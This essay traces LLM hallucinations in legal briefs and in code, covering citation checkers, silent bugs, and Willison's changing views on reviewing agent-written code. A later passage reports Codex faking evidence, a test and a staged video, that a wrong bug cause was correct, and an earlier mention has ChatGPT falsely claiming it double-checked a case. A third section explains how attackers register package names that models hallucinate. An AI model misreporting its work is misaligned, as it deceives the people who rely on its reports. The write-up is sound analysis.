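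### Why lawyers kept doing it

Willison guessed that lawyers return to LLMs despite the cautionary stories because legal research takes so much time. Pfefferkorn's figures are consistent with that. Of the 129 law firms and offices in her sample, 90% were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers, and such lawyers often lack time and support staff. But she also thinks that some lawyers never read the stories, and she found many who had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Judges have become less patient with that explanation. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that one judge called ignorance of the risks "no longer an excuse" and fined the lawyer $1,000.

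Some lawyers kept citing invented cases after being caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who, after learning that he had cited an invented precedent, promised that it would not happen again, then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence.

Specialist legal research tools also hallucinate, though a lawyer could conclude from *Mata* that ChatGPT is unsafe and an established legal publisher's product is not. In one case from May 2025 in Charlotin's database, the lawyers had used Lexis+ AI and pointed out that its maker advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research systems. ChatGPT was still the most common tool in Pfefferkorn's sample, appearing in 18 of the 34 cases where a tool was named.

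Willison's prediction covered other professionals too, and he has recorded failures among them. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price of a $440,000 report for the Australian government. It had used generative AI to help produce the report, and had to correct citations, reference entries and the summary of a court case. In April 2026 Willison argued that journalists are better prepared for AI than most professions, provided they treat it as one more unreliable source. A month later The New York Times corrected an article that had attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. Two incidents can't show how common such mistakes are, but the second shows why journalists need to meet Willison's condition.

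### What citation checkers catch

Software can now catch fabricated citations like those in *Mata*. Free Law Project, the non-profit behind the CourtListener archive, offers a free tool that looks up a citation and shows the case it leads to. Another version, for developers, compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the archive and flags those it can't find. The check has to compare case names as well as volume and page numbers. The numbers ChatGPT gave for *Varghese*, for example, fall within a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, and UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same citation.

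Looking up a case can confirm that it exists, but not that it supports the point a lawyer cites it for. In Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Hicks warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will still appear in a database search, and that a quick skim may not reveal the error if the case concerns a related area of law. She recommends reading the case carefully. Her other examples of errors that a lookup misses are citing an overturned decision and conceding a point the client did not need to give up.

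These harder mistakes may be becoming more prominent. In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May to require anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. A lookup can confirm that an authority exists, but checking that a citation is accurate may require reading the case.

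*Varghese* contained mistakes of both kinds. Several of the cases it cited did not exist, and a checker would have flagged them. It also cited a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, with the correct name, volume and page, but *Rimstat* is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, not whether bankruptcy pauses the time limit for filing a lawsuit.

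## Invented functions and libraries in code

Willison often heard developers complain that they had lost confidence in using LLMs for code after seeing one invent a method (a function that belongs to a particular kind of object) or a whole library. His reply of 2 March 2025 rested on the fact that a program stops with an error when it calls a non-existent function. Running the code therefore gives programmers something like an automatic citation checker.

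In that post, Willison compared inventions in code with inventions in prose. To catch a false statement in an essay, a reader needs scepticism and skill at checking facts, but a programmer only has to run the code and read the error. The programmer can then fix the mistake or paste the error back into the chatbot. A coding agent, which runs its own code and reads the errors, will often correct the mistake before anyone sees it.

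He considered silent errors the real risk and wrote that they "happen all the time!" Running the code exposes an invented function but may not expose a silent error.

### A median function in three versions

The median of a list is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of them. Suppose an LLM writes the function in three ways:

```python
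import statistics

def median_a(values):
    return statistics.middle(values)       # no such function

def median_b(values):
    if len(values) == 0:
        return statistics.empty_median()   # no such function
    return statistics.median(values)

def median_c(values):
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

`median_a` fails the first time anyone uses it, whatever the list contains. Willison had this case in mind when he wrote that invented methods are "instantly obvious".

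`median_b` also calls an invented function, but only for an empty list. Python doesn't look for the function until it reaches that line, so the program could work for months before crashing on an empty list. In languages such as Rust and Go, the compiler translates the whole program before it runs, so it would reject the same mistake.

`median_c` uses no invented functions or libraries. It correctly returns 2 for `[1, 2, 3]`, but for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` it returns 3 instead of 2.5, without an error. To notice, someone has to try a list with an even number of values and know what the answer should be. Running the code shows whether the functions on each line it reaches exist, but not whether the result is what the programmer wanted.

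Willison advised programmers to test code by hand and never to trust it until they had seen it work. He wrote that neither careful code review nor a comprehensive set of automated tests can prove that code does the right thing. When he had assumed that a rarely used branch worked and hadn't run it, he had almost always come to regret it. Testing by hand would expose the bug in `median_b` if the tester thought to try an empty list. He also warned that LLM code usually looks excellent, with good variable names and convincing comments, which tempts people to skip testing.

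He suggested that developers who see a lot of invented functions and libraries try another model, which might have better training data for their platform. They could also paste in a few dozen lines of example code, because models are good at imitating it, or choose older libraries, which a model is more likely to know. The tip about older libraries may be out of date. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, Willison (2026) described telling agents to use Showboat, a tool he had just written that was probably too new to be in their training text.

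### Whether an invention is a warning

Willison had little patience with people who gave up on LLMs after seeing an invented method. He assumed that they had spent very little time learning to use the tools, and his "cynical side" suspected that some had been looking for an excuse. The following week, the programmer Chris Krycho (2025) replied in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepting Willison's ranking but drawing the opposite lesson. Whether a function exists is about the most basic thing to get right, and software can check it without running the program. Krycho argued that a tool that gets this wrong will "certainly get other, subtler things wrong as well", so developers who lose confidence at that point are right to do so.

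Willison and Krycho recommend much the same behaviour in practice. Willison's rule is never to trust code until it has worked, and Krycho thinks Willison is productive with LLMs because he has learned that lesson so thoroughly. They disagree about developers who quit using LLMs. Krycho has the stronger argument, since Willison's post gives developers a reason to keep using LLMs without trusting them, but no reason to trust them more. Krycho's "certainly" goes too far, though. A model may invent a method in an obscure library and still write sound code for a familiar one, so developers can't infer from a single invention how many hidden mistakes to expect.

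Coding agents complicate Krycho's point. If an agent calls `statistics.middle`, gets the error and fixes it, the user may never learn that it happened. The fix removes the warning, but the mistakes it pointed to may remain. The agent would leave `median_c` unchanged because it raises no error.

### Reading code that nobody wrote

Willison ended his post with a reply to developers who say that if they have to review every line an LLM writes, they might as well have written it themselves. He said they were "loudly declaring" that they had neglected the skill of reading other people's code, and suggested that they practise on code from LLMs. This annoyed people more than the rest of the post.

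Several programmers disputed this. One who had done many security audits said that dense code takes longer to read than to write, particularly when the comments and variable names may not match what the code does. Others pointed out that a reviewer can normally work out a colleague's plan or ask about it, and can judge from the colleague's record how closely to look. A reviewer has much less of this information about an LLM's code. Another objection was that people who write a program themselves remember how its parts fit together, which makes them much faster at fixing it.

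Willison answered the last of these from his own experience. He was responsible for more than 200 published packages and had long ago stopped trying to remember how they all worked, so he relied on documentation, automated tests and using the same conventions everywhere. Someone replied that he was an extreme outlier, and that most programmers work on one to three codebases, which they can get to know well.

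Practice makes people better reviewers, but it doesn't answer the complaint about time, which has grown stronger. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani argues that review used to keep up only because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph. Osmani is enthusiastic about agents and uses them to sort the changes people propose to his open source projects, but he thinks the hard part of the job is now deciding whether to trust the code.

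### When an invented package becomes real

Willison's argument has a gap that he was in a good position to notice. Hallucinations in his sense include invented libraries as well as functions. Programmers usually download libraries as packages, by name, from a public registry where anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can ask LLMs common programming questions, note which non-existent packages they repeatedly recommend, and publish malicious code under one of those names. A programmer who then follows the recommendation will install the package successfully, and the program will also run if the attacker has made the package do what the LLM described.

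In April 2024 Willison had written about a demonstration of this by the security researcher Bar Lanyado. Lanyado asked several LLMs 2,500 questions about five programming languages and platforms and recorded which invented packages came up more than once. One was `huggingface-cli`, which the models told people to install when the correct name was `huggingface[cli]`. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name in January 2024 and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people who followed an LLM's advice was probably lower. Willison doesn't mention the attack in his March 2025 post.

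The omission matters because Willison's main advice does not help here. A malicious package can do its damage as soon as someone runs the program, and some packages run code during installation. Checking that the package exists doesn't help either, because the attacker has made sure that it does. Lawyers face the same weakness when they look up citations, although nobody published *Varghese* with malicious intent.

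In a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often LLMs create such openings. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages against lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. An attacker needs names that come up repeatedly, so the researchers also took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never appeared again.

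The models in that study are now old, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. A lower rate would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an attacker needs only one invented name that enough people are told to install. Coding agents add to the danger because they may install a package without anyone reading its name.

Willison's sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, are a partial remedy, although he designed them mainly for other risks. In November 2026 he released three that can restrict which internet addresses an agent's code may contact. A malicious package inside one could still run, but it would have trouble sending stolen passwords to its author. Earlier that year, in March, Willison admitted that he himself mostly ran Claude Code directly on his Mac with its permission checks switched off, despite being, he joked, the world's foremost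 expert on why nobody should.

Sometimes a program's owner adds the commands that models invent. Steve Yegge, who wrote Beads, a command-line tool for coding agents, watched which commands the agents tried and added the ones that didn't exist. After four months Beads had more than 100 subcommands, and Yegge reported that nearly every guess by an agent was correct. This works because Yegge controls both the names of the commands and what they do, whereas in a public registry, the first person to claim an invented package name decides what the package does.

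### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

The other half of Willison's argument, that silent errors are the real danger, is harder to measure because test results don't show the mistakes that tests miss. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used human review as well as tests. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed the code that had passed and judged that none of it was ready to use as it stood, and that fixing it would take an experienced developer 20 to 30 minutes on average.

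This only partly supports Willison's view that passing tests isn't enough. The reviewers complained mostly about missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code, which make a program hard to maintain but don't make its answers wrong. The sample is also small and comes from a model released in February 2025.

An agent can also fake the evidence that its work is correct. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer who blogs as danluu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said it had written a test that confirmed it. When danluu asked for a video, Codex produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed afterwards. After trying to reproduce the bug by hand, danluu found that the video showed an artificial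 environment built to look as though the bug had appeared. The next change Codex named was the right one, and danluu still thought the exercise had saved a lot of time.

The false video is a more elaborate version of ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese*. It is also a problem for the advice in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (Willison, December 2025), which recommended getting coding agents to prove that their changes work, for example by taking screenshots. Willison did not propose this as a substitute for the programmer's own check, and danluu's experience shows why programmers still need to check for themselves.

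### What Willison stopped doing

In the December post, his strictest statement on testing, Willison was angry about junior engineers who sent colleagues huge, untested changes and left reviewers to find the faults. He wrote that two steps were required. Programmers must see the code work correctly themselves, then add an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. He thought programmers no longer had an excuse for skipping automated tests because LLMs could write them, and by March 2026 he was writing that such tests were no longer "even remotely optional".

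By then he was starting every session with an agent by telling it how to run the tests and asking it to write new ones before the code. He had always found this method tedious, but didn't mind an agent spending a few minutes on it. The order matters in a case like `median_c`, because a test written from the definition of a median can expect 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, while one copied from the function's output would expect 3 and the faulty function would pass. He also had agents run the finished program and try it out, which often exposed bugs that the tests had missed. In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had written automated tests for a new feature of his database tool sqlite-utils, Willison asked it to try the feature out, and it found two minor problems.

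In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) writes that coding agents often made mistakes until November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made them reliable enough for daily use. In April 2026 he said that code was easier for agents than almost any other kind of work because "either it works or it doesn't work", while it is much harder to tell whether an essay or a lawsuit is any good. He allowed for "a few subtle hidden bugs", though a year earlier he had said that such mistakes happened all the time. Better models could account for the difference, but the comparison still makes code seem a little easier to check than it is, because a function like `median_c` can work on some lists and fail on others.

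In May, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for software that other people would use. He had previously firmly distinguished professional work with agents from "vibe coding", in which people ask for a program and never look at the code. He thought vibe coding was fine for personal tools but "grossly irresponsible" for anything that could hurt someone else. Now he found the two blurring in his own work, which he called "quite upsetting".

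Willison's defence was that he had never read all the code he depended on. At a large company, if another team provides a service for resizing images, an engineer reads its documentation, uses it, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. But he acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because, unlike Claude Code, a team has a reputation to protect and can be held to account. He also worried about the "normalization of deviance", in which people get away with skipping a precaution so often that skipping it comes to seem safe. Each time an agent wrote correct code without supervision, he became more likely to trust it when he shouldn't.

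In March 2025 Willison told critics that reviewing every line of code was a skill they ought to practise. Fourteen months later he was no longer reviewing every line himself. That doesn't prove the critics right about the early tools, but it does suggest that they were right about how much work reviewing takes. He has kept his other recommendation, that someone must run the code, although agents now do much of the running. He has also extended it to other people's software. Agents can produce good documentation and thorough tests in half an hour, so he no longer takes these as signs of quality, and would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for a couple of weeks.

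Some teams have gone further in replacing human reading with other checks. Jarred Sumner, whose company belongs to Anthropic, had Claude rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. The rewrite added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to sensibly read. Sumner relied on agents reviewing one another's work and on a test suite with a million assertions, each a statement about what the program should do. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed. He had an unusually good way to check the result because Bun already had a working version and tests that didn't depend on the old language, neither of which a new program has.

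In October 2026, Willison quoted engineers on the Claude Code team who consider "did a human read the code?" an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. Those questions are a reasonable way to decide how much code to read if somebody understands the program well enough to answer them. The same month, Willison ended up with a program he didn't understand. He had typed a one-sentence request on his phone, including a word he hadn't intended, for an extension that would let the SQLite database answer queries in another query language. Claude Code worked on it for more than 12 hours. He wrote that it was "not remotely feasible" to review the result and that even following the documentation would take serious effort. He wasn't sure what the software was worth if he couldn't, or wouldn't, spend the time to understand it.

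Willison is still enthusiastic about coding with LLMs. An agent now writes and describes most changes to his projects, which arrive as pull requests (packages of proposed changes). In *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;*, Willison (2026) found the descriptions accurate but too long to read, so he puts a short introduction that he has approved at the top and collapses the rest. On 24 November, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) doubted that he would ever go back to typing most of his code. Eight days earlier, he had told *Lenny’s Podcast* that typing was the only part of an engineer's job that was fading (Willison, 2026). He said engineers were still responsible for making software fast and secure, and he had trouble imagining someone without technical knowledge producing software good enough for other people to use.
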